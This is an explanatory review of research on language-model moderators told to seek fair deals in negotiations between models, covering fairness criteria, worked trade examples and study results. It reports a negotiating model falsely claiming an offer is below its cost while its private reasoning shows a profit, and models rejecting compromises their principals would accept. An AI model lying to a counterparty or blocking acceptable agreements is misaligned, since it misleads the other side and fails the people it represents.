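# Moderator agents told to promote fairness: how they change negotiation between language models

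## What a moderator agent is and what it can do in a negotiation

A moderator agent is a large language model that takes part in a dialogue as a third party with no stake in the outcome. Researchers also call it a "mediator", "facilitator" or "chair". The negotiators are usually language models too, and each bargains for itself or for someone it represents. Some designers tell the moderator in its prompt to favour a fair or balanced outcome. How much this instruction can change the negotiation depends on the moderator's powers, which range from making remarks that the others can ignore to deciding the outcome alone.

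Language models already bargain with each other outside the laboratory. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold for about seventy people. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a study of what trading agents ought to know about each other, reports that the agents closed 186 deals involving more than $4,000. The person or organisation an agent bargains for is its principal, and the bargaining agent is a party.

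### How two models negotiate

A language model retains nothing between requests, so an ordinary program has to run the conversation. On party A's turn, the program assembles a text, sends it to the model and reads the reply. It adds the public part of the reply to a shared transcript, then does the same for party B, and continues until the parties agree or reach the message limit. In the main experiments of Erdogan and colleagues, A and B are two copies of the same model, and they are opponents only because of the text each one receives.

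Each text gives the model its role, its objective and the rules in standing instructions, which many systems send as a "system prompt". Erdogan and colleagues told every trading agent to maximize the utility of its own final holdings, and to treat the other side's benefit only as a clue to what that side would accept. The text also contains the transcript so far, the offer on the table and the number of messages left. The model must reply with an action (propose, accept or wait), the quantities to exchange and a message for the other side. Their main trading game allows at most eight messages, and the agent sending the last one may accept a standing offer but not make a new one.

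Each agent's text includes only its own party's private information. A buyer's agent may need to know that its principal hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. If the seller's agent learned of the $1,000 limit, it would know how much more it could ask for. Parties can reveal private information in conversation, but nobody verifies what they say. In one published conversation about a single item, a seller with a cost of 22.4 rejected an offer of 25 as "below my cost". The seller had just calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning field, which the program does not pass on. A moderator that reads only the transcript cannot detect the false claim any more easily than the buyer can.

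Designers can choose whether every agent sees the whole discussion. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) found that groups of models with restricted views of the discussion took longer to agree and performed about as well, so he often prefers full transparency. But unlike bargaining parties, his agents had nothing to hide from one another, because they were cooperating on tasks such as translation and question answering.

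### Gains, and an example with two goods

Suppose A holds 3 units of good X and 1 unit of good Y, and values each X at 5 and each Y at 95. B holds 1 X and 3 Y, and values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. (The numbers follow one of the markets in the trading experiment of Erdogan and colleagues.) Each party holds 3 units of the good the other prefers, so both can gain from a trade.

A party's gain is what it gets from a deal beyond what it would have with no deal. Here the no-deal outcome is simply that both keep their goods, which means a gain of zero for each. If A gives 3 X for 3 Y, it receives goods that it values at 3 × 95 = 285 and gives up goods that it values at 3 × 5 = 15, so its gain is 270. B receives 3 × 55 = 165, gives up 3 × 45 = 135 and gains 30. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

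| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 X | 2 Y | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 2 X | 1 Y | 85 | 65 | 150 |

The social optimum is the outcome with the largest sum of gains, in this case 3 X for 3 Y. An X is worth 50 more to B than to A, and a Y is worth 50 more to A than to B, so every unit that moves to the party that prefers it adds 50 to the sum. The sum depends only on how many units move, and the rate of exchange determines how A and B divide it. Adding A's points to B's assumes that a point means the same for both, which the experimenters try to ensure by making each party's two values add up to 100.

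Neither side is worse off under any of the four deals than with no deal. By contrast, trading 2 X for 3 Y would give A 275 and B −25, so B should refuse it. One deal can also be better than another for both sides. Moving from 2 X for 1 Y to 3 X for 2 Y raises A's gain from 85 to 175 and B's from 65 to 75, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Moving from 3 X for 1 Y to 3 X for 3 Y is harder to judge, because the total gain rises by 100 while B's falls from 120 to 30. Whether a moderator should push for this change depends on which criterion of fairness it follows.

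### Why designers add a moderator

Without a mediator, A and B may well settle on 2 X for 1 Y. Each knows only its own values, so neither can see that this trade, though it benefits both, captures only half of the available 300 points. If they knew each other's exact values, they could find the better trades, but each would also know how far it could push the other. Erdogan and colleagues suggest giving the exact values only to a mediator, which can then construct an agreement without revealing them.

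Deadlock is another reason to use a moderator. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is a test environment for mediators that uses training cases from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one case, a drug company and a health insurer are stuck over a contract for a new medicine, disputing both discounts and the drug's place on the insurer's list. The goal is a mediator that notices such a breakdown on its own and steps in promptly. In other settings, the worry is that participants will keep useful facts to themselves, so the facilitator prompt in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of group decisions, instructs the model to get everyone to share what they know.

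Some of the reasons for using a moderator are mundane. Becker, who surveyed 20 multi-agent studies, describes central agents that keep the others in their assigned roles, and a classifier that labels a negotiation as ongoing, finished or unlikely to succeed. Without such a check, the parties can keep exchanging messages at their principals' expense.

A moderator can also succeed at one aim while failing at another. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, note that a facilitator can push people to a result while some of them get talked over, or keep everyone comfortable while the group achieves nothing. They therefore measured both how participants felt and whether the group reached a deal.

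### What the moderator may do

The least powerful kind of moderator can only speak. In *ProMediate*, the mediator follows the conversation and decides when to step in, and when it does, the program skips the other speakers for that turn. In *GUIDE*, by Liu and colleagues, the facilitator explicitly chooses whether to speak after every participant's message and cites the playbook rules that support its choice. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) gave the moderator of a debate between two models either a "Neutral" persona or a "Consensus Builder" persona, which prompts the debaters to look for common ground. In the X and Y negotiation, a moderator of this kind could ask B whether it would give up a second Y for a third X. Neither model has to answer, but the question enters the transcript, which both models read before every reply.

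A moderator can also choose who speaks. *AutoGen* (2023), a framework for building applications from agents that converse, includes a group chat manager that repeatedly selects a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to everyone. The controller in *Consilience* (2026), a system for group decisions, guides the discussion without writing any of it. It can have an agent challenge the leading option, ask the agent furthest from the group to explain its position, call on the agent that has spoken least, or end the discussion with a vote.

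Control over the order of speaking can decide who gets the money in a negotiation. Erdogan and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.1 bargain over the price of one item, with the seller's cost and the buyer's value known to both. When the negotiation was limited to one offer and one answer, sellers who reached a deal took 97.3% of the joint gains on average if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. With six messages, the gap narrowed to 74.5% for sellers who went first and 32.6% for those who went second. The experiment had no moderator, and the advantage of moving first varied a lot between models. Still, the results suggest that a moderator with no opinion about the price could shift it just by letting one side speak at the right moment.

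Rewriting messages goes further than controlling when a party speaks, because it changes what the party says. Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, placed a third model between two negotiating models. Whenever one designated negotiator, such as the seller of a house, broke a social norm, the third model reworded the message and the program passed the new version to the other side. The aim was to remove the offence and keep the talks on course. The risk is that if the third model turns a firm refusal into a polite hesitation, the other side may infer something about the sender's limits that the sender never said.

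A moderator can also propose a deal that the parties may refuse. In the mediated trades of Erdogan and colleagues, a third copy of the model drafts a trade, each party privately accepts or rejects it, and the trade goes through only if both accept. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), the mediator receives the facts of the dispute and drafts a proposal with the points of contention, the legal bases and a solution. The parties can then agree, disagree or suggest an alternative over several rounds.

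The right to refuse a proposal gives a party only limited protection. Every deal in the table above is better than no deal for both sides, so if B accepts any deal that leaves it better off, it will accept 30 as readily as 120, and whoever drafts the proposal decides how the gains are divided. A party can also misjudge whether a deal leaves it better off. In 8 of 90 price negotiations in which it knew only its own cost or value, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no trade, and only a safeguard in the program stopped it.

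A moderator with binding power decides the outcome itself. Economists call this arbitration and distinguish it from mediation. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009), a theoretical comparison of the three, a mediator is a neutral third party whose recommendation is not binding, while in arbitration the two sides commit to following the recommendation. The clearest example among language model systems is *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which simulated a spine surgery department with seven roles. The chair alone rules whether to operate now, run more tests, treat without surgery, postpone, or leave the matter undecided for another round. When the parties can't veto a ruling, the procedure itself doesn't prevent one that leaves someone worse off than no deal would. For disputes between people, IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution* recommends a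 non-binding stage before any binding one, on the grounds that it lowers unrealistic expectations and encourages the sides to settle voluntarily.

A moderator can have some of these powers without the others. The chair in the simulated department has the last word but doesn't choose who speaks, since the program fixes the order. The *Consilience* controller can close a discussion without having contributed an argument to it. A moderator's knowledge is also separate from its powers, and a mediator that knows both parties' exact values but can only speak may do more than an arbitrator that has to guess them.

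Game theorists use "mediator" in a different sense. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models games in which the mediator does not talk. Players may delegate their move to it, and it acts only for those who do, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone, makes it safe to delegate and puts cooperation in each player's own interest.

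### Where the evidence comes from

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on negotiation between models that varies only the moderator's fairness instruction. The evidence has to come from related work.

| Study | Who is talking | What the moderator's prompt asks for | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reza | Two models in a debate | Consensus, or neutrality | Speaks |
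| Liu and colleagues, *ProMediate* | Models that play people with preset preferences | General or socially skilled mediation | Speaks |
| Liu and colleagues, *GUIDE* | Groups of three people | Good facilitation, by hand-written or self-learned rules | Speaks |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Two trading models | The largest sum of gains | Proposes |
| Bai and colleagues | Seven models in a clinical meeting | A consultative, autocratic or avoidant manner, or none in particular | Decides |

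The trading experiment is the closest to a real bargain, with private values and computable gains. But its mediator pursues the social optimum rather than fairness, and the mediated version differs from direct negotiation in its procedure as well as its instructions. Bai and colleagues' experiment is the most tightly controlled. They replayed identical case reports in every run, changed only the prompts of the chair and its deputy, and included a neutral moderator for comparison, a chair told to run the meeting "as you see fit". But their doctors have no gains to divide, and neither do Reza's debaters. Reza measures agreement by how similar the two final positions are in wording and meaning, which can show that a moderator brings models together but not whether either of them gave up too much.

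The *GUIDE* facilitator worked with people, and one of their tasks was a negotiation in which they had to form a team and divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and ruled out an even split. People can resent a moderator, or stop listening to it, in ways that a model may not, so results from these groups are only a hypothesis about how model parties would behave. Results from *ProMediate* are likewise only a hypothesis about people, because its "humans" are models with a list of preferences and an assigned attitude to conflict.

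## What "fair" and "best for everyone" tell the moderator to do

A moderator may be told to seek a fair deal, the deal that is best for everyone, or both. These aims can conflict. In the X and Y example, the deal with the largest total gives A nine times as much as B, and every more even split has a smaller total. A moderator told only to be "fair" has to decide how much of the total to give up.

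### Four criteria and the deals they favour

Let a be A's gain and b be B's. Six trades leave both parties better off than no deal:

| A gives | B gives | a | b | Sum | Product | Smaller gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 X | 1 Y | 90 | 10 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 80 |
| 2 X | 1 Y | 85 | 65 | 150 | 5,525 | 65 | 20 |
| 2 X | 2 Y | 180 | 20 | 200 | 3,600 | 20 | 160 |
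| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 | 9,600 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 X | 2 Y | 175 | 75 | 250 | 13,125 | 75 | 100 |
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 | 8,100 | 30 | 240 |

No deal is literally best for everyone, because A gains most from 3 X for 3 Y and B gains most from 3 X for 1 Y. The usual substitute is the social optimum, the deal that maximises a + b, which here is 3 X for 3 Y. The sum doesn't depend on who gets the points. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a paper on distributing resources while protecting personal data, notes that average welfare is the same whether half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0 or everybody has 0.5, so this criterion ranks the two populations equally.

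The Nash product, a × b, is largest when 3 X are traded for 2 Y, where it is 175 × 75 = 13,125. Because the gains are multiplied, the proportional change in each determines whether the product rises or falls. If the parties move from 3 X for 1 Y to 3 X for 2 Y, A's gain more than doubles while B's falls by three eighths, so the product rises. A third Y would raise A's gain by about half but cut B's by 60%, so the product would fall.

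Under the smaller-gain rule, the moderator chooses the trade that makes the smaller of the two gains, min(a, b), as large as possible. That trade is 3 X for 1 Y, where A gains 80 and B gains 120. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, use this rule as their formal definition of fairness and call it the "egalitarian bargaining solution".

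A moderator that strictly minimized the difference |a − b| would recommend no deal, because the difference is zero if nobody trades. Among the trades that help both sides, it would choose 2 X for 1 Y, with a difference of 20, although 3 X for 2 Y gives each party more. Reducing inequality is therefore a different aim from helping the worst-off. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), a paper on trade-offs between fairness and performance, gives the two aims separate formulas.

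Three of these criteria are points on one scale. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of communication strategies in AI tools, describes a family of welfare functions with a single parameter, γ, for aversion to inequality. A γ of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the Nash product, and infinity gives the smaller-gain rule. In the usual version, each gain g counts as g^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or as log g when γ is 1, and the best deal has the largest total of these terms. For X and Y, the best deal is 3 X for 3 Y up to a γ of about 0.5, then 3 X for 2 Y up to about 3.9, and 3 X for 1 Y beyond that. The smallest difference is not on the scale because it measures only the gap between the parties' gains, not their size.

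The product and the smaller-gain rule have a weakness in larger groups. Both are zero if one party gains nothing, however well the others do, as *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* also observes. In a negotiation with ten parties, every deal would score zero if one party could not gain from any of them.

The choice of trade can also depend on how each side's points are scaled. If B's points counted double, the smaller-gain rule would favour 3 X for 2 Y, as would choosing the smallest difference among trades that help both sides. If they counted triple, the largest sum would also change, to 3 X for 1 Y. Only the Nash product would still select the same trade, because scaling b multiplies every product in the table by the same factor. The other criteria all require the two principals' points to be comparable. A moderator also has to account for parties that report false values.

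How much the criteria conflict depends on what the parties are bargaining over. In a used-car example from Shea and Yu, the seller will not accept less than $10,000 and the buyer will not pay more than $11,000. Every price in between yields a total gain of $1,000, so the moderator cannot use the sum to choose a price, but the other three criteria all give $10,500. The conflict over X and Y would also disappear if the parties could trade money, with each unit worth one point to both. A could then give 3 X and 120 units of money for 3 Y. Each party would gain 150 points, satisfying all four criteria.

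### What models do when the prompt only says "fair"

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested what models take "fair" to mean. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B ten problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. The prompt asked the model to imagine that a few people had asked it to help divide some goods. It listed what each good was worth to each person and asked for the allocation the model considered fairest. The model couldn't split a good but could throw one away, and some problems added a little money. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

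In most of the problems the model had no stake, so it was like a moderator with binding power and complete information. But it had no conversation to run, and the recipients were only lists of values. The recipients started with nothing, so what each person received was also that person's gain. The table shows the percentage of answers that met each criterion, and one answer can meet several.

| Criterion | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
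|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference | 30.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Worst-off person gets the most possible | 34.4 | 33.3 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| No envy | 43.8 | 40.9 | 51.1 | 38.6 | 25.8 |
| Largest sum | 12.4 | 24.3 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 36.2 |

People chose the most equal allocation about four times as often as the models did. In one problem with three recipients and four goods, 26% of people chose the split that gave everyone exactly 45 points. The largest sum came from a split of 47, 93 and 20. Llama 3 gave this answer in 62% of its runs, and it was also Gemini's most frequent answer, at 36%. Claude preferred 47, 48 and 43. Hosseini and Khanna then changed the values to make the alternatives to an equal split much more unequal, but no model chose the equal split in more than 10% of runs.

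Claude's answer of 47, 48 and 43 is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's goods. The models met this fairness criterion most often, and it can allow very uneven gains. The social optimum, a trade of 3 X for 3 Y, is envy-free even though A gains 270 and B gains 30. B does not envy A because it values its own 4 X at 220 and A's 4 Y at 180. The smaller-gain rule favours a trade of 3 X for 1 Y, which is not envy-free, because A values its own 2 Y at 190 and B's 4 X and 2 Y at 210.

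The models neglected equality partly because they failed to find the equal allocation. When Hosseini and Khanna put four or five ready-made allocations in the prompt and asked the model to select the fairest, GPT-4o selected the perfectly equal one in more than 60% of runs on each of five problems, and Claude did so in more than 70% on four of them. Gemini and Llama 3 still selected it in less than 2% of runs, so failing to find it can't be the only reason those two neglected equality.

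The models' explanations suggest why searching was hard. They often gave out the goods one at a time, each to someone who valued it highly. This leads to the largest sum, because each good adds to the sum separately. Finding an equal division requires comparing whole allocations, and there are already 256 of them when four goods can each go to one of three people or be thrown away.

Having money to distribute did not help the models much either. In one problem, an allocation that used 5 units of money made everyone's total equal. People proposed it 55% of the time, GPT-4o 8%, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did. A moderator that proposed allocations the same way would miss the side payment that reconciles the four criteria in the X and Y example.

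These models date from 2024. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on a longer task. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned 50 jobs, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. A worker earned a commission for every job it received, even if it failed the job. The prompt asked the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently", and the mayor saw updated figures for inequality and productivity after each assignment. The efficiency score was reward per unit of computing cost, and the fairness score was one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A fairness score of 1 means every worker received the same number of jobs.

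The fairness scores ran from 0.415 for GPT-5 to 0.637 for Kimi K2, while assigning jobs at random scored 0.817. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency and so produce severe inequality. But their baselines show that some of the inequality was just poor allocation. A simple rule that favoured the most productive workers reached an efficiency of 122, while no model got above 70. Another simple rule, which gave each job to the worker with the fewest so far, scored higher than Grok 4 on both fairness and efficiency. Several models with high ratings as chatbots relied heavily on the initial ability scores and gave too little weight to how the workers performed.

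Shi and colleagues tested whether stronger wording would change the result by adding a sentence or two to the prompts of ten models, whose fairness scores averaged about 0.5. Warning the mayor that unfairness could lead to dismissal raised fairness by 0.08 on average, as did promising that fairness would strengthen its position. Appealing to justice as a principle added only 0.02, and appealing to the team's shared culture added only 0.03. Average efficiency fell in all four cases. Shi and colleagues infer that incentives work better than moral arguments, but the two incentive prompts also contained a direct order, "You must be fair", which the appeals to values lacked. That order may explain part of the difference.

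Nobody appears to have repeated Hosseini and Khanna's planner experiment on models from 2026. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) included one such model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but asked it to judge its own share as one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. The model answered the same questions as 150 people had. Its answers are evidence about how a party might judge a moderator's proposal, and only indirectly about the moderator.

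When the question showed everyone's treasure and the share was proportional or close to it, people called their share acceptable 86% of the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra did so 19% of the time. Like the other advanced reasoning models, it almost always accepted envy-free allocations but almost never accepted those that met only a looser standard of fairness. Han and colleagues warn that such a model could block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted. If this carries over to bargaining, a moderator may find that model parties reject a reasonable compromise because they can see that the other side did better.

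### A fair hearing and a fair outcome

All the criteria so far apply only to the deal itself. Researchers who study people treat the fairness of the procedure separately, and a moderator can achieve either kind of fairness without the other. It could give A and B equal time, summarise both accurately and still end up with 3 X for 3 Y. Or it could calculate the Nash product from the parties' private values and announce 3 X for 2 Y before either had spoken.

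Equal turns do not guarantee equal influence. In the one-offer price negotiations of Erdogan and colleagues, each side spoke once, but whoever made the offer took nearly everything. To make the procedure fair, a moderator has to consider who makes the last offer as well as who has spoken least. It could choose the order at random, for example.

An equal hearing can still improve the deal by bringing out information. If the moderator asks both parties which good they would rather keep, it can learn that A prefers Y and B prefers X without learning either party's exact limits. Human parties may also value being heard for its own sake, but whether being heard affects what model parties will accept is an open question.

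Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, go further and argue that fairness emerges from the interaction between agents. They had two models debate for three rounds how a hospital should divide intensive-care beds, medicines and nursing hours among eight patients. One model followed an ethical framework supplied through retrieved documents. The other either had no such guidance or had instructions or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need. The final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither model's own allocation met. There was no moderator, and Chaki and colleagues still needed outcome measures to show that the debate had helped. Their result supports letting the parties argue, but it does not remove the need to choose a criterion for the deal.

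### How to word the instruction

The three prompts below are illustrations, and each leaves something different to the moderator's discretion.

| Prompt | What it settles | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Help the parties reach a fair deal." | That fairness matters | The criterion, the procedure and how much of the total to give up |
| "Give both parties the same number of turns, and ask each about its priorities before you propose anything." | How to run the conversation | Which deal to propose |
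| "Among the deals in which both parties gain, propose the one with the largest product of gains." | Which deal is best once the gains are known | How to estimate the gains and how to treat the parties |

When a prompt is vague, small changes in wording can change the criterion. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for an allocation "acceptable by all", the "most desirable" allocation or just "an allocation" instead of a fair one, all four models shifted towards the largest sum. They did not test "best for everyone", but it seems similar enough to these phrases that a designer should expect a similar shift.

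Details unrelated to fairness also affected the answers. For three of the four models, changing the order of the goods or people could change the most frequent answer. Asking for the answer in a fixed data format straight away changed Claude's most frequent answer in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three. Programs that run negotiations often need replies in such a format. Hosseini and Khanna avoided the problem in their main experiment by letting the model answer freely and then asking for the formatted version. In the job experiment of Shi and colleagues, requiring the model to justify each choice in one short sentence lowered DeepSeek-V3's fairness from 0.59 to below 0.5 but hardly changed GPT-5's.

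A procedural prompt is easier to check, since anyone with the transcript can count turns and look for the required questions. It also works when the moderator has no information about the parties' values. But when the moderator has to propose a deal, it again relies on its own idea of fairness. If it has only the quantities, it may propose trading one unit for one unit, which looks even but gives A 90% of the gains from every such trade in the example.

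A formula removes the ambiguity about the criterion, provided that the model can apply it. Hosseini and Khanna described a criterion in the prompt and asked for the allocation that met it. In the problem where everyone could have 45 points, Claude found the largest sum in 96% of runs but the equal split in only 6%. GPT-4o was the best of the four models at equal splits, at 13%. It made little difference whether the prompt told the models that they "care" about a criterion or set it as their task. Chaki and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 did not consistently follow an explicit ethical framework.

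Newer models are probably better at the arithmetic, but there is little reason to leave it to them when the values are known. Each party in the example can give between 0 and 3 units, so an ordinary program can quickly check all 16 combinations. The moderator can then explain the result and answer objections. If the values are private, the moderator first has to estimate them from what the parties say, and errors in those estimates can make the formula's result wrong.

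The designer also has to state which deals the formula applies to. Without the words "in which both parties gain", choosing the smallest difference leads to no trade, and choosing the largest sum could, in other negotiations, leave one side worse off than before. A prompt can combine a formula with rules for the conversation, so that both parties speak before the moderator calculates anything.

Han and colleagues also suggest having the model report the criterion it used along with its recommendation. If the moderator proposes 3 X for 3 Y and explains that it chose the largest total, B at least learns why it would get only 30 of the 300 points and can object to the criterion as well as the deal.

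## What a moderator changes in what agents say

The parties do not normally see the moderator's prompt, so a fairness instruction affects them only through the messages the moderator writes. Researchers have studied the effects of such messages mostly in debates rather than negotiations. They can quite easily change how agreeable models sound, but the models' positions change much less.

### How the moderator's message reaches the parties

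B's model generates each reply from B's instructions and the shared transcript, which includes the moderator's latest message. Suppose A has offered 2 X for 1 Y, and the moderator asks, "Since you both gain from this, would B give up a second Y for a third X?" Nobody had mentioned a second Y. B's reply will probably address it, and A will then read both the question and B's answer. The moderator has also introduced the idea of mutual gain, which either party can repeat or dispute later, even if the moderator says nothing more.

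The transcript can also affect which information an agent receives. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026), each agent has its own collection of documents. From the second round on, the program picks the passages most similar to the discussion so far and inserts them into the agent's prompt. The system had no moderator, but if one kept asking about fairness, the program would probably start retrieving passages about it.

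The direction of a message's effect is harder to predict. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma with and without exchanging messages before each choice. The program put the messages into both agents' prompts. With messages, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick cooperated more in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less in Vietnamese. GPT-4o agents cooperated slightly less in all three languages. These games also had no moderator, but the results suggest that more communication doesn't always lead to more cooperation.

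### Rewriting a party's message

In an early approach from 2024, Hua and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to simulate negotiations over a product, a house and a salary. A third model, the "remediator", rewrote rude messages before the other side read them, rather than persuading the sender to change them. The program introduced the rudeness at random, giving each message from the seller or job seeker a 40% chance of having to break a social norm. The negotiators spoke Chinese because GPT-3.5 was unlikely to produce such messages in English.

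GPT-4 judged that trust had increased in 74% of the house negotiations without rude messages. Rude messages lowered this to 64%. A remediator with only a written instruction raised it to 66%, and the best version of the remediator to 75%.

The best version also had eight earlier rewrites in its prompt as examples. Hua and colleagues selected them by simulating how the negotiation would continue after each rewrite and scoring the result. Price made up 0.7 of the score, while reaching a deal, trust and the business relationship made up 0.1 each. A higher price benefits the seller, whose messages the remediator was rewriting, so this third model helped the seller rather than both parties. A moderator with no stake in the outcome would need a score that counted both parties' gains.

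### A moderator that looks for common ground

The moderator in Reza's debate experiment changed the conversation only by taking part in it, so it more closely resembles a moderator told to promote fairness. Two gpt-oss-20B agents debated 100 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Both agents had the persona of a "contrarian debater" and an incentive to persuade. Each debate lasted five rounds, and the two conditions were meant to differ only in the moderator's persona, which was either "Neutral" or "Consensus Builder".

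Reza used an embedding model to measure how close the debaters ended up. The model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

With the neutral moderator, the similarity between final positions varied widely, and many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7. With the consensus builder, most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95, and fewer debates ended below 0.7. Reza shows these results as distributions and gives no average for either condition, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction.

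The type of moderator also affected how the range of arguments changed during the debates. Under the neutral moderator, the range narrowed after the first round and then stayed about the same. Under the consensus builder, it narrowed, widened slightly in the third round and narrowed again. Reza suggests that once the debaters had exhausted their initial disputes, the moderator's prompts sent them back to broader ideas in search of agreement. This is plausible, but a small rise in one round is weak evidence for it.

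The moderator hardly changed how the debaters rated themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence in their arguments was 0.782 and 0.786 under the neutral moderator, and 0.785 and 0.781 under the consensus builder. "Cognitive dissonance", their rating of the inner conflict they felt when updating a belief, stayed between 0.182 and 0.186. Their ratings of effort and empathy were also similar. Reza concludes that the moderator guided the debate from outside without changing how the agents reasoned.

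The confidence ratings are weak support for this conclusion because they hardly varied elsewhere either. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, average confidence stayed between 0.849 and 0.856 whether the debate had three rounds or seven, and whether the agent was an "evidence-driven analyst" or a "values-focused ethicist". Similar confidence under two moderators is therefore little evidence about the agents' reasoning. The effort ratings are stronger evidence, because the analyst consistently reported more effort than the ethicist. But Reza acknowledges that all self-reports are only proxies and may come from pattern-matching.

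### Similar wording and real agreement

The similarity scores can also hide disagreement. An embedding model may place "B should give up a third Y" and "B should not give up a third Y" close together because they share a subject and almost every word, even though they are opposite positions. A case study that Reza presents as an example of polarisation illustrates the problem. The agents debated whether film critics judge films by ideology, and their similarity was 0.793 after the first round, 0.726 after the second and 0.770 after the third. Reza counts a debate as having low agreement if its similarity is below 0.7, and this one finished above that level.

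Models also converge when nobody asks them to. In the Llama-3.2-3B experiment, the analyst and the ethicist debated 362 topics under a neutral moderator, and their final positions had an average similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. A high score under a consensus-building moderator therefore doesn't show that the moderator caused the agreement, unless there is a comparison. The contrarian experiment's main strength is that it included one. But neither experiment included debates without a moderator, so even the neutral moderator may have contributed to the convergence.

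Agents can change their answers without being influenced by other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five GPT-4o agents and focused on the questions where their answers differed. Agents changed their answers 37% of the time when they had to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, 47% when they saw those answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. In cases where an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, it adopted another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the others' answers. The agents did influence each other, but simply comparing their answers before and after they saw each other's would have greatly exaggerated that influence.

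In another test, Hao and colleagues found that a neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%. Moderators often ask parties to reconsider, so some of the changes in position that follow may come from the request itself rather than from the moderator's or the other side's arguments. A good experiment would include a condition in which each party receives the same request but no new information. The size of the effect would depend on the model, since the share of answers that changed without any peer information ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

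These questions had correct answers, unlike most disputes that need a moderator. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used 50 survey questions about political and social issues, with fixed answer options. Two or three agents answered independently and then debated. On each turn, an agent had one of three instructions: a friendly one to seek common ground, a neutral one, or a hostile one to test the other's position. The agent wrote a reply, rated how much it agreed with the argument it was answering, and restated its own position. The other agents saw only the reply.

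The tone instruction greatly affected the ratings. Depending on which models took part, agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Their positions were much more stable. In two-agent debates, they switched options on only about 4% to 5% of turns. They still held their initial option at their last turn in 92% to 97% of cases.

Some of the agreement in these figures may have been genuine, because agents that chose the same option at the start had no reason to switch. Qian also varied the tone from turn to turn, so the final figures do not isolate the effect of an entirely friendly debate. The instruction to seek common ground was in the debaters' own prompts. A moderator can only make that request during the conversation, where it competes with each party's standing instructions, so a moderator may well affect the wording less.

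Some expressions of agreement predicted that an agent would switch options. When one agent leaned towards disagreeing and the other replied that it strongly agreed with the objection, the second agent switched every time in debates within a single model or model family, and 55% of the time in debates between families. When it replied that it leaned towards disagreeing, it switched in at most 3.1% of cases. Accepting an objection is therefore better evidence that an agent will change its position than general friendliness is. In a negotiation, a moderator could look for one agent conceding a specific point that the other has raised against its offer.

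The moderator would still have to judge how much an agent agrees from its text, which can sound more agreeable than the agent's own rating. A separate model classified the replies in Qian's experiment without seeing the ratings or the tone instructions. It matched the agents' own ratings in 82% to 92% of cases, but classed 19% to 28% of the replies rated "leaning agree" as "strongly agree". A moderator that made the same error would stop looking for objections too early.

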